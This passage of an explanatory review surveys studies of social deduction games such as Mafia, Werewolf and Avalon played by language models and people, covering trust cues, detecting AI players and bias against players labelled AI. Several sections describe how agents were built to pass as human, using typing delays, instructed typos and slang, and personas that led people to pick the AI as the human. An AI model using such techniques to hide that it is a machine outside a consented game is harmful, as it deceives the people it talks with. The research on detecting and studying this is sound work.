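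The biggest limitation is that the models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and the models that played So Long Sucker all predate Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Patel's Clocktower ratings imply that GPT-6 Astra would beat even Opus 4.6 about 92% of the time. Patel attributes the improvement to better coordination, better strategy and greater consistency over a long game. The earlier agents struggled in those areas, so we can't assume that late-2026 models would also contradict themselves about being the doctor or spend the game attacking each other.

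A model that beats other models may not fool people as easily. Gemini 3 Flash was the best impostor in Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft tournament and dominated the longest AI-only games of So Long Sucker, but it won hardly any games that included a person.

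## What makes players trust or suspect one another?

Players often vote someone out over a habit that looks suspicious but is no more common among guilty players than innocent ones. A habit is evidence of a player's side only if it is more common on one side. If werewolves change the subject twice as often as villagers do, seeing someone change the subject doubles the odds that they are a werewolf.

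### Talking a lot and saying nothing

Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, had people play Mafia by typing. Players tended to vote out whoever talked a lot, as they also do in games that include an AI, yet the mafia talked more than the bystanders. The researchers think the mafia talked more because they know everyone's role but have fewer votes, so they must persuade bystanders to vote with them. A classifier told the two roles apart with 70.3% accuracy, better than the players did.

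That study was published only as an abstract, but *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022) gives details of the games. The 44 usable games had 421 players, 87 of them mafiosi. Mafiosi sent an average of 8.9 messages each, and bystanders 4.2. Part of that gap may arise because the mafia kill only bystanders at night, so mafiosi survive longer and have more days to talk.

Silence was some evidence of innocence in these games, though mafiosi can stay silent to look innocent. Only three of the 72 players who never wrote anything were mafiosi, but that count probably overstates the link. The games seem to have opened with a night, when the mafia killed a bystander before anybody could talk, which would account for 44 of the 69 silent bystanders. Among the other 28 silent players, 11% were mafiosi, compared with 23% of everyone still alive on the first day.

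The classifier's 70.3% is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't specify the mix of roles in the test. If it matched the games overall, where about 79% of the players were bystanders, a program that called everyone a bystander would have scored higher. In the 2022 paper, the two best classifiers scored 74% on five test games, the same as calling every speaker a bystander would have. They were more useful for ranking suspects, placing the mafiosi roughly one and a half places higher than a random order would in games with about eight speaking players. Kao and colleagues also found that players' words carried some information about their roles. Their LLM detector named both mafiosi correctly in 12.6% of transcripts from 28 of these human games, against 2.6% by chance.

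The people playing gained little from that information. The mafia won about two games in three, close to the 70% that random voting would give them in a ten-player game with two mafiosi that opens with a night.

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero also labelled what players said in five games. Mafiosi named other players and pushed for someone's elimination about twice as often as bystanders did, but they also sent twice as many messages. The more telling differences were that mafiosi never expressed confusion and asked whom to eliminate four times as often. In one test game, the classifier assigned the highest probability of being mafia, 98%, to a bystander who kept naming and accusing others.

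Liars do not always talk more. *How the Brunswikian Lens Model Illustrates the Relationship Between Physiological and Behavioral Signals* describes a face-to-face game of missions and votes, much like *The Resistance*, in which up to eight people regularly rated each other on seven-point scales. Slides by Judee Burgoon, who works on the project, show that spies came across as less dominant than villagers, a pattern she calls "hiding in the weeds". A player who had learned from typed Mafia to suspect talkative people would therefore have suspected the wrong ones. According to slides by her colleague Jay Nunamaker, players still trusted spies less than villagers, and trust fell as the game went on, although villagers regained some of it.

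### Accusing someone makes the accuser look better

LLMs can earn one another's trust by accusing other players. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages in which one LLM cast suspicion on another during games of Werewolf. They asked 40 models with up to 120 billion parameters to judge each message as a player on the village's side. The models rated how it changed their view of the accuser and the accused, from −3 (much more likely to be a villager) to +3 (much more likely to be a werewolf).

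| Who made a direct accusation | Change for the accused | Change for the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| A player on the village's side | +0.98 | −0.51 |
| A werewolf | +0.74 | −0.34 |

Accusing someone made players suspect the target more and the accuser less, even when the accuser was a werewolf. Voicing a vaguer suspicion had about half the effect on the target but a slightly larger effect on the accuser.

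When a model already trusted the accuser, it turned against the target about as much whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a werewolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues think the models failed to consider that a trusted player may be lying. But a villager who trusts two players equally has no reason to treat their accusations differently, so the mistake was to trust the werewolf in the first place. The models also grew more suspicious of players accused by someone they already distrusted, which is harder to excuse. Only models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted these accusations when they came from a werewolf, and they became more suspicious of the accuser instead. The study did not test the leading closed models.

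LLM players can also be much too sure of their suspicions. *MafiaScope* (2026) reports on 30 games played in Russian by DeepSeek models. When non-mafia players reported at least 80% confidence about someone's role, their confidence averaged 89.6%, but they were right only 61.4% of the time. Their later votes tended to follow their suspicions, so these errors could make the innocent side lose.

Honest players with a secret are especially likely to be suspected. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), LLM players rated how suspicious they found each statement in Werewolf. The doctor averaged 61%, the seer 55%, the werewolves 53% and plain villagers 48%. The doctor and seer hedge and leave things out so that the werewolves won't find them. Suspicion of the seer fell from 57% to 49% once the seer had revealed what they knew. These figures are rough, because the paper gives the number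 of statements as 7,320 in the abstract but only 324 in the results. Hedging is still a plausible explanation, since a careful seer and a werewolf both have good reason to be vague.

### Does it pay to be agreeable?

In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, released in August 2026, Wenwen He and colleagues ask whether an LLM does better by pushing its own view or by listening and going along with others. They first gave models a 70-item multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten items adapted from the research literature and 60 written by LLMs. Answers they classed as persuasive scored towards 100, and those they classed as compliant scored towards 0.

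Kimi K2 scored highest, at 94.6, and GLM 4 lowest, at 86.0. All the models are near the persuasive end, so "compliant" here means slightly less persuasive than the others. Many items also resemble exam questions, such as what the six basic principles of influence are, or why people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. A high score may show that a model knows the research on persuasion without showing much about how pushy it is.

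Each model then played 72 eight-player games of Werewolf with random roles. Models nearer the persuasive end won 40% to 51% of their games, and those nearer the compliant end won 54% to 57%. The closest models in the two groups were only two wins apart, with 37 and 39. The more compliant models also identified more roles correctly (44% to 53%, compared with 35% to 42%).

This is a correlation across a few models that differ in many other ways, such as age: GPT-3.5 is years older than Gemini 3.5. A model that reasons better will probably identify more roles and win more games, whatever its manner.

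The researchers next fixed which models played which roles and ran 20 games of each arrangement. Readers can work out which model played which role from the published figures on role guessing. The researchers ranked the developers from most persuasive to most compliant as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance. The games included two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and one model from each of the other developers.

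| Werewolves | Seer and witch | Werewolf wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|
| Both OpenAI models | Zhipu, ByteDance | 2 (10%) |
| Both OpenAI models | Google, Alibaba | 2 (10%) |
| Google, Alibaba | Both OpenAI models | 5 (25%) |
| Zhipu, ByteDance | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 4 (20%) |
| Zhipu, ByteDance | Both OpenAI models | 9 (45%) |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek | Zhipu, ByteDance | 9 (45%) |

Wenwen He and colleagues compare the werewolves' 45% and 10% win rates and conclude that compliance helps werewolves hide. The good team did identify fewer roles in the two arrangements where werewolves won 45% of games (47% and 54% of roles) than in the two where they won 10% (72% and 73%). But both 10% results come from the same pair of older OpenAI models, which may just be weak werewolves. The two most compliant models also won nine games in one arrangement but only four in another, where Anthropic's and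 DeepSeek's models were the seer and witch. With 20 games per arrangement, that difference and some of the others could be luck.

The paper also concludes that compliance helps cooperation in honest roles, but the fixed arrangements offer little support for this. The good team won 75% of games when the seer and witch were more compliant models, and 73% when they were more persuasive ones.

In the last test, each game had one person and seven LLMs. Of 20 volunteers, 12 qualified by finishing the questionnaire in 700 to 1,400 seconds and scoring at least 35. The person's team won seven of ten games when the person was on the good team and eight of ten when the person was a werewolf. With so few games, the true win rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 93% for the good team and 44% to 97% for the werewolves. The researchers call this a consistency check, but they did not compare persuasive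 people with compliant ones, so it can't show whether being agreeable helps a person in either role.

In one published game, a human werewolf falsely claimed to be the seer, vouched for a player running on Gemini 3.5, and told everyone to vote out another player. The Gemini player publicly backed the werewolf on both of the first two days, but it voted for a different target on the first day and helped vote the werewolf out on the second. Its public statements were therefore a misleading sign of whether it trusted the werewolf.

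Although the evidence is weak, the problem is real. A villager who goes along with the group may be cooperative or sycophantic, and a werewolf who does the same may be hiding, but the other players see the same behaviour. If the group rewards a quiet, agreeable manner, both sides have a reason to adopt it. Villagers then can't use that manner to tell who is on their side, and a player who makes an awkward but correct accusation takes a greater risk than one who stays quiet.

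### Politeness made no difference

A friendly tone may not earn trust, at least among AI agents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, using seven-player Werewolf games between agents that all ran on the same DeepSeek model. Each agent first decided what its message should do, such as recommend a vote, and then worded it. The researchers changed only the wording and replayed that day of the game from a saved point. A blunt message might begin "P1, vote to execute P2 today", and its friendly version "P1, let's stick together on this one". In a separate test, they made the speaker's vocabulary and sentences simpler or more elaborate.

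Agents rated every other living player's reliability from 1 to 10. For an agent on the village's side, this rating is a measure of trust. If it suspects someone of being a werewolf with confidence $c$, on a scale up to 10, its rating of that player is

$$\text{trust}=11-c$$

so a player it is certain about gets a 1. A werewolf's rating records something else, namely how sure it is of its guess about another player's identity, and Li and colleagues do not treat it as trust.

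The model can answer differently each time, so the researchers also replayed each day without changing any words. Ratings moved by 0.62 points on average in these control replays. Across 30 games and 4,335 replays, changing politeness or the range of language added at most 0.01 points to this average. No effect on votes or night actions remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

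The main measure counts how far the ratings moved in either direction, so it could easily miss a small but consistent rise or fall. In an exploratory analysis of direction, the village side's trust in the speaker was 0.08 points lower when the wording was friendly throughout. That difference may be chance, but it is no sign that friendliness increased trust.

Politeness also didn't reveal which side a player was on. In a separate set of 30 games with no rewriting, 87% of the werewolves' potentially confrontational messages were blunt, compared with 88% of the plain villagers'. These results come from a single model judging copies of itself, and people may respond more to charm. If compliance does help an AI werewolf, that may depend more on whom it accuses and whose lead it follows than on how nicely it talks.

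### Reputations that last from game to game

Players who meet again can also judge each other by past games. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (April 2026) studied this in 188 games of Avalon played only by AI agents. In the main experiment, five agents running on GPT-5.1 played 50 of those games in a row. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on the other players, which they could use in later games.

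In their notes, the agents described a player differently depending on the player's role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and one. The agents wrote these notes after the roles were revealed, so the difference may not mean that they could tell Good players from Evil ones by their behavior. An agent that has just learned that Bob was Evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, even if he behaved exactly as he does when he is Good.

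These reputations still affected later games. The study counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes up to game 20. Alice and Diana had the most, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana received 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 Bob and Eve received. The gap was 38% when the count excluded the times leaders chose themselves.

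But roles were dealt afresh each game, so a good reputation was no evidence that a player would be Good in the next one. Reputations may partly have reflected who had been dealt Good roles more often early on. The agents sometimes recognised the danger, as when Bob warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

Even a good record in the current game can mislead, because Evil players may cooperate at first, as DeepRole learned to do in self-play. The Evil GPT-5.1 agents let early missions succeed in 27 of 76 five-player games (36%) when the model had little time to reason, and in nine of 12 (75%) when it had more.

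Suppose a Good player in a five-player game watches two others complete the first mission. Of the six possible Evil pairs, one has both members on the mission, four have one and one has none. If an Evil player on the mission plays Success with probability $s$, the chance that a particular member of the successful team is Evil is

$$\frac{s^2+2s}{s^2+4s+1}$$

With the two percentages above as rough values for $s$, the successful mission lowers that chance from 50% to 33% when Evil players have little time to reason, but only to 45% when they have more.

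## Can players tell which of them is the machine?

People who know that an AI has joined their game of Mafia have to work out which player it is, as well as who is in the mafia. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put one AI player into each of 21 games played by text chat and asked the people afterwards which player it had been. Most identified it correctly, although it had been designed to pass unnoticed.

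### Deciding when to speak

In most of the games described so far, players spoke in turn. In a group chat anyone can write at any moment, so a program that answers every message immediately, or writes only when addressed, will soon look odd. Eckhaus and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses when to speak as well as what to say. It runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and calls the model in two steps.

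The first call is the scheduler. The model gets the chat so far, with the time of every message, and answers "wait" or "send". The prompt also includes an instruction to be as talkative as the others if the agent has written less than an equal share of the messages ($1/n$ when $n$ players are still in the game), or to let other people have their turn if it has written more. With eight players the threshold is 12.5%, so an agent that has written two of the first 20 messages is encouraged to talk more, while one that has written four is told to hold back.

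If the answer is "send", a second call writes the message. Its instructions are to write one short, casual sentence without punctuation, in the style of the latest messages. The program then waits one second per word to imitate typing. An eleven-word message appears eleven seconds late, so it doesn't reflect anything the others wrote in the meantime, which also happens when people type slowly.

The scheduling worked well. The agent sent 4.3 messages per day of the game, compared with 4.5 for the average person, and the gaps between its messages were similar to people's. It had good reason to avoid extremes, since the player voted out was most often the one who had written the most that day. This doesn't prove that talking causes suspicion, because accused players have to write more to defend themselves. The agent won about as often as people did, both as a mafioso and as a bystander, though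 21 games are too few for a close comparison.

### Did people struggle?

The 64 participants knew that one player was an AI but not which one. After each game they named their suspect, and 59.6% of the answers were correct. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that people "struggle to detect the agent".

The games had 7.9 players on average, so each person had about seven others to choose from, and a random guess would have been right about 15% of the time. People were right about 60% of the time, four times the rate expected by chance. If everybody answered after every game, there were 144 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger, because people in the same game were judging the same agent after the same conversation.

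Practice may have helped, since participants played 2.25 games on average and learned after each one which player had been the AI. Players got new names for the next game, but the model behaved the same way. People who had already played at least once filled 80 of the 144 human seats. The paper doesn't separate first games from later ones, so newcomers may have done worse than 59.6%.

The agent's messages were less convincing than its timing. They averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people, even though the agent was instructed to be brief. It also repeated itself more than twice as often as people did. Based on the published averages and their spread, a player who named whoever wrote the longest messages would have been right about four times in five. Many people evidently missed this clue, just as the festival visitors in *RogueAI* missed the liar's hedges. The players also had to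 find the mafia, and the day lasted only two minutes in the example that Eckhaus and colleagues print.

A simple classifier did better still, separating the agent's messages from people's with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are correct with the share of the target messages it finds. The score is less impressive than it looks, because only 211 of the 2,558 messages came from the agent. A program that called every message human would get an F1 of 0.96 for human messages. Eckhaus and colleagues don't say which kind of message the 0.98 refers to, or whether they tested the classifier on messages it hadn't seen in training.

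After learning which player was the AI, people rated it from 1 to 5. It got 2.6 for similarity to a human, 3.0 for the relevance of its messages and 3.2 for their timing. Knowing it was the AI may have lowered all three ratings, but their order fits the message counts. We don't know how much the scheduler helped the agent hide, because no group played with a badly timed version. The survey also came at the end, so it can't show how many people recognised the agent early enough to use that in the game.

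Chance levels are a problem in other group tests too. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 LLM agents into chats of four, without secret roles, and asked everyone after three minutes who the humans were. They report that people were 72.1% accurate, against a 12.5% chance of guessing a whole room correctly. But the 72.1% seems to count individual players, not rooms. People were right half the time when they called someone human, and they found 65.8% of the humans. All three figures are consistent only if about 28% of the players being judged were human, in which case calling everybody a machine would also have scored 72%.

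### Children against their own doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes DoppelBot, a game whose only aim is to find the machines. Three to five schoolchildren chat on laptops under code names such as Fox and Tiger. An equal number of AI players join them, each impersonating one of the children, so a child may end up arguing with an AI player over which of them is the real child.

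The doubles run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Before the game, each child enters a name, a school grade, a favourite animal, a hobby and a fun fact. Whenever a new message appears, the double's program prompts the model to decide whether to respond and to give a reason. If it decides to respond, the model drafts a plain reply and then rewrites it to match the child's messages. For example, it might change "No, I am the real Carlos" to "nah fam its me fr fr".

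Every round starts with a question that everyone must answer, such as which superpower they would like. After 100 seconds of chat the children vote, and a player leaves only if a majority agrees. In the main study, three children played against three doubles for three rounds. The children had to remove a double in every round to win, so they lost if a single vote was wrong or split.

The main study took place at a summer camp for middle schoolers. On the first day, 79.3% of the children's votes went to AI players. On the second day, the children filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which made their AI doubles more like them, yet the share of votes for AI players rose to 86.7%. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.10). A separate analysis of 215 individual votes also found better detection on the second day.

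These figures are much higher than the 59.6% in Mafia, but the task was easier. Three of the five other players were machines, so a random vote in the first round would be right 60% of the time. Each child also knew that the double claiming to be them was a machine, so they could vote correctly every time until it left the game. The hard part was convincing the other two children, who had to decide which of two players called Carlos was telling the truth. Since the vote needed a majority, some children probably followed their friends instead of judging for themselves, which Schumacher and colleagues mention as a limitation.

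The remaining votes, about 21% on the first day and 13% on the second, went to real children. The paper doesn't report how many children were voted out, but it says players often made the mistake of removing classmates with good spelling and grammar. "Kids don't use grammar when typing", one child explained. Another admitted voting out two humans in the first game, one for spamming the chat and one for "talking like an AI".

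At first the children looked mostly at how the others wrote. They noticed players who kept repeating that they wanted to be a vet, announced their hobbies unprompted, answered the opening question before anyone else or used outdated slang such as "fam". Later they began to ask about things a program in a chat window couldn't know. Such messages rose from 3% to 15% of the sampled messages, and messages coordinating votes rose from 13% to 24%. One child typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Another asked how many people were in the chat, and a double answered six, although every child knew only three of the players were people.

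These questions worked because the children sat in the same room. Strangers playing Mafia online have no wall in common to ask about.

### Typos, slang and bad manners

An online game had shown years earlier that people's ideas of machine writing can be unreliable. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, chatting with a stranger for two minutes and then guessing whether it was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report that players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. The bots ran on models of that period, including GPT-4.

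Many players took typos and slang as signs of a person. The designers had expected this and told some bots to misspell words, skip capital letters and use slang. In chats where a player commented on spelling, players recognised bots only 54.7% of the time. Rudeness was even more misleading, as players recognised vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time. Players recognised rude people as human 86.7% of the time, compared with 73% for people in general and 69.2% for those who were overly polite.

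The same belief, that typos are a sign of a person, led players to accept bots in *Human or Not?* and children to vote out other children in DoppelBot. Typos are good evidence of a person only if nobody has told the AI to make them, which takes one line of instructions. A person who normally spells carefully would have to make deliberate mistakes throughout the game to avoid being taken for a machine.

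The personality an AI is told to adopt can matter more than which model is used. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused transcripts from an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI side by side and had to pick the person. In the 557 pairs of chats it kept, people were right 54.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the AI had no assigned personality, they were right 68.5% of the time. When its instructions described an introverted, nerdy student who was into internet culture, the figure fell to 39.9%, meaning that people usually picked the AI as the human.

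The transcripts still contained clues. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, picked the right chat 89.4% of the time, and the personality made no difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time against Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified Eliza every time but were much less reliable against the nerdy student. A program that detects one kind of machine can miss another, and people who have learned to spot a clumsy Llama model may likewise miss a better one.

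Everyone in these tests was looking for a machine, but in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), Flamino, Modi and colleagues didn't tell participants that some of the people they were debating diets with were actually agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2. In 17 mixed debates, 14 people (27.4%) called another player a bot. Some of the agents gave themselves away by replying to their own messages, greeting a partner halfway through a conversation or writing at length in a formal style, while others met people who were already suspicious. The count leaves out anyone who had doubts but kept quiet, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59.6% in Mafia. One person in an all-human debate also accused another person of being a bot.

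### A liar or a program?

In *Human or Not?* a stilted answer can only suggest a machine, but in Mafia or Werewolf it can also suggest guilt.

Suppose Ana, a human, is playing with six others, one of whom is an AI, and she doesn't know which. Before anyone speaks, Farah has a one in three chance of being a werewolf and a one in six chance of being the AI. Then Farah gives a stilted answer. The middle column of this table shows made-up rates for how often each kind of player does that.

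| Who Farah might be | Chance beforehand | Chance of a stilted answer | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, in either role | 16.7% | 60% | 0.100 |
| A human werewolf | 27.8% | 30% | 0.083 |
| A human villager | 55.6% | 10% | 0.056 |

The last column adds up to 0.239. The AI accounts for 0.100 of that, so the chance that Farah is the machine has risen from 17% to 42%. A third of the AI's 0.100 covers the case where the AI is a werewolf. Adding the 0.083 for a human werewolf makes the chance that she is a werewolf (0.033 + 0.083) / 0.239, or 49%.

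If Ana learns that Farah is the AI, that chance should fall back to 33%, because this AI sounds stilted whatever its role. If she learns that Farah is human, it should rise to 60%. Players who don't suspect that an AI is present will estimate it at 60% even when the stilted player is a harmless AI. This was a risk in the trial of GRAIL in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, where participants knew of no bot that could explain odd phrasing.

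The opposite mistake is to treat guilt as a sign of being a machine. Suppose Ana has heard Farah's stilted answer, and the moderator then turns over Farah's card. If Farah was a werewolf, the chance that she is the AI should fall from 42% to 29%, because lying already explains the answer. If she was a villager, it should rise to 55%. Guilt would make her more likely to be the AI only if the AI sounds much stranger as a werewolf than as a villager.

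This also gives a human werewolf a reason to imitate a machine. If Ben is the werewolf and Ana thinks he is the AI, she will forgive his stilted answers. In *Human or Not?* some people pretended to be bots, often with phrases such as "As an AI language model", but their partners still recognised them as human 75% of the time. One of the DoppelBot children enjoyed "pretending to be AI", even though this could only hurt the child's own side in that game.

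No study of a secret-role game seems to have measured suspicion that a player is a machine separately from suspicion that the player is an enemy. DoppelBot can't separate them, because every machine is an enemy and every person is a friend. In Eckhaus and colleagues' study, the AI was sometimes in the mafia and sometimes a bystander. They recorded votes during the game and guesses about the AI afterwards, but didn't report whether people who recognised the AI were more or less likely to vote against it.

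The closest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players run European powers and make and often break alliances. Everyone knows which country each player has, so there are no secret teams. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero, an AI that Meta introduced in 2022. The players marked who they thought was an AI and which messages they thought were lies.

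People identified Cicero reliably, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found it less deceptive than the human players, so being recognisable as a machine was not a sign of dishonesty in these games. It is harder to tell whether players treated it as a sign of dishonesty, because a player who agrees to a move and then makes a different one may have lied or only changed plans. Testing whether a machine-like manner draws suspicion by itself would require people to judge the same messages with and without knowing that an AI wrote them.

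Mafia could provide a cleaner test than Diplomacy because the game assigns each player a role, so researchers know who is guilty. They could give the AI both roles equally often and ask each player, after every game day, how likely it is that a given player is in the mafia and how likely it is that the same player is the AI. If people confuse being the AI with being in the mafia, an innocent AI with an awkward style should attract more suspicion than an innocent person, and the difference should be smaller among players who have correctly identified the AI. Eckhaus and colleagues have published their games, including the votes, so a rough version of this comparison may already be possible, although with 21 games it could detect only a large effect.

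## Do people treat a player differently once they believe it is an AI?

If Ana decides that Farah is the AI, she may trust Farah less, even if Farah plays exactly as before. To measure this effect, researchers need to change what people believe about a player while keeping the player's behaviour the same. They have done this most carefully in bargaining and trust games. These games have no secret teams, so players worry only about how selfish or reliable the others are.

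### The price of a label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points among themselves. Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent either Human or AI. Players couldn't see their own labels, so they couldn't adjust their play to fit them.

Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. They bargained without talking, by picking a division of the points on a grid. A split became final once at least two players had stayed on it for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to nothing after two minutes. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and players were paid for one round, chosen at random. The analysis covers 2,234 people from 776 groups. The table shows their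 average earnings per round.

| Labels in the group | Players labelled Human | Players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three Human | 80.5p | – |
| Two Human, one AI | 88.2p | 65.9p |
| One Human, two AI | 87.3p | 75.6p |
| Three AI | – | 76.8p |

In groups that mixed the two labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled Human. A single player labelled AI in a group with two labelled Human did worst, earning 25% less than the other two. When all three players had the same label, their earnings depended much less on which label it was. The AI label seems to hurt players mainly when others can favour someone labelled Human instead.

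The bias began with the opening offers, in which players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the Human 3.3 points on average and the AI 2.4. Final agreements included the AI players in 83.5% of rounds and the Human players in 88.2%, but this difference explains only 29% of the gap in earnings. The other 71% arose because AI players got less when they were included. Godazgar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment using the same game, in which women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of agreements.

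Most of this penalty has no counterpart in Avalon, where teammates win or lose together, so nobody can offer a player a smaller share of the victory. Exclusion could carry over, because a leader can leave the AI off a team. But a Good player who leaves out a Good AI hurts their own side, while a bargainer who shortchanges the AI keeps more points. Five-player Avalon has only three Good players, so if the AI is one of them, any three-person team without it must include an Evil player.

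Godazgar and colleagues also varied how they described the AI players. They told some groups that these were independent agents trained on human play, and others that some players might have handed their decisions to such an agent. The penalty was 16.0p a round for independent agents and 14.8p for agents playing on a person's behalf. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that delegation cut the penalty by about half, but there is no sign that people became much kinder when they thought a human would get the money.

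The experiment can't show why people offered AI opponents less. They may have expected an AI to bargain differently, or felt it had a weaker claim to a fair share. The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, even though everyone watched the "AI" players bargain like people. The youngest players showed the strongest bias, so unfamiliarity with technology is not an obvious explanation. Players under 30 offered Human opponents 0.86 points more than AI opponents, compared with 0.47 points more among those aged 50 or over.

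About 31% of the people who joined a group dropped out or failed a check, and the published counts don't break them down by label. If people labelled AI gave up more often, the true penalty could be somewhat different. About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI opponents were real.

### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

The same reluctance appears in five short two-player games that Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues ran online from the University of Konstanz for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). Of the study's 3,552 participants, 2,905 played the games.

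One of the games was the Trust Game, with smaller sums than in the version described earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the Stag Hunt, both do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than by not cooperating. In the Coordination Game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split, and the other can accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing.

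A January 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, who still received the winnings. The other player made each decision twice, once assuming a person had decided and once assuming ChatGPT had.

| Game | Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | Sends money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust Game | Amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | 56% | 49% |
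| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination Game | Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum Game | Amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum Game | Smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

People were less trusting, generous and cooperative towards ChatGPT than towards humans, and slightly more demanding. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so people who held back in the Stag Hunt for fear that it wouldn't cooperate were wrong and lost money. In the Trust Game, however, ChatGPT often returned little. People were therefore right to send it money less often, though possibly by luck, since they got no feedback between games and couldn't find out how ChatGPT behaved.

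In another condition, players could hand a decision to ChatGPT without their partner knowing. They did so 41% of the time, and most people expected others to do it. Yet they treated these unidentified partners just as they treated people. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they raised payoffs. It averaged 0.71 towards people who had chosen to decide for themselves and 0.63 towards ChatGPT when a person had handed it the decision. If players had allowed for a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, the index should have been about

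$$0.59\times 0.71+0.41\times 0.63\approx 0.68$$

It was 0.71, so an unidentified partner got the full benefit of the doubt.

The study's design may have exaggerated this contrast, because people who knew when ChatGPT was deciding had to make two decisions side by side, which encourages different choices, while people who didn't know made only one. The bargaining study suggests that such comparisons enlarge the bias but don't create it. When players faced one Human and one AI, their opening offers to the two differed by about 0.8 points. Offers still differed by about 0.5 points between players who faced two Humans and players who faced two AIs.

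### When people prefer the AI

In some tasks people defer to a machine more than to a person. In the Carnegie Mellon study *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), people worked with an AI teammate to solve chess puzzles and design trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. The researchers told some participants that the teammate was human. People accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. How well the pair did depended on the teammate's skill, not on whether the participant thought it was human.

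People can also come to prefer AI partners in a game about trust. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people, using a version of the Trust Game that resembles choosing a teammate in Avalon. A selector with ten points asks two candidates a question, reads their answers, and then either keeps the points or invests them in one candidate. The chosen candidate receives 30 points and returns as many as they like. Some candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average, while people returned 11.

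When icons showed who was a bot, selectors at first favored people. In the first two of ten rounds, they chose a bot 36% of the time and a person 53%, but in the second half of the game those figures were 54% and 39%. Even in the early rounds, selectors predicted that bots would return at least as much as people, so the early bias didn't come from expecting a lower return. They may have preferred to give the points to a person, who could use them.

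People can also cooperate with an openly labelled AI as much as with a person, depending on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a chat before each round and a new partner every time. Some played with people, and others with LLM agents instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the pair's, with a slight preference for its own. When people knew what they were playing with, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents kept every promise.

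Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did. But the three kinds of agent also differed in how they talked and reasoned, so the broken promises may not have been the reason people cooperated more.

The label may also matter less when nobody can tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players contributed to a group and received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole. Their cooperation depended on the group's behaviour, not on whether a teammate was labelled an AI. They rated their teammates about equally fair and trustworthy either way, though they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. A failed mission in Avalon gives similar feedback, but players can see who made each proposal and how each person voted.

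### Skill, motive and guilt

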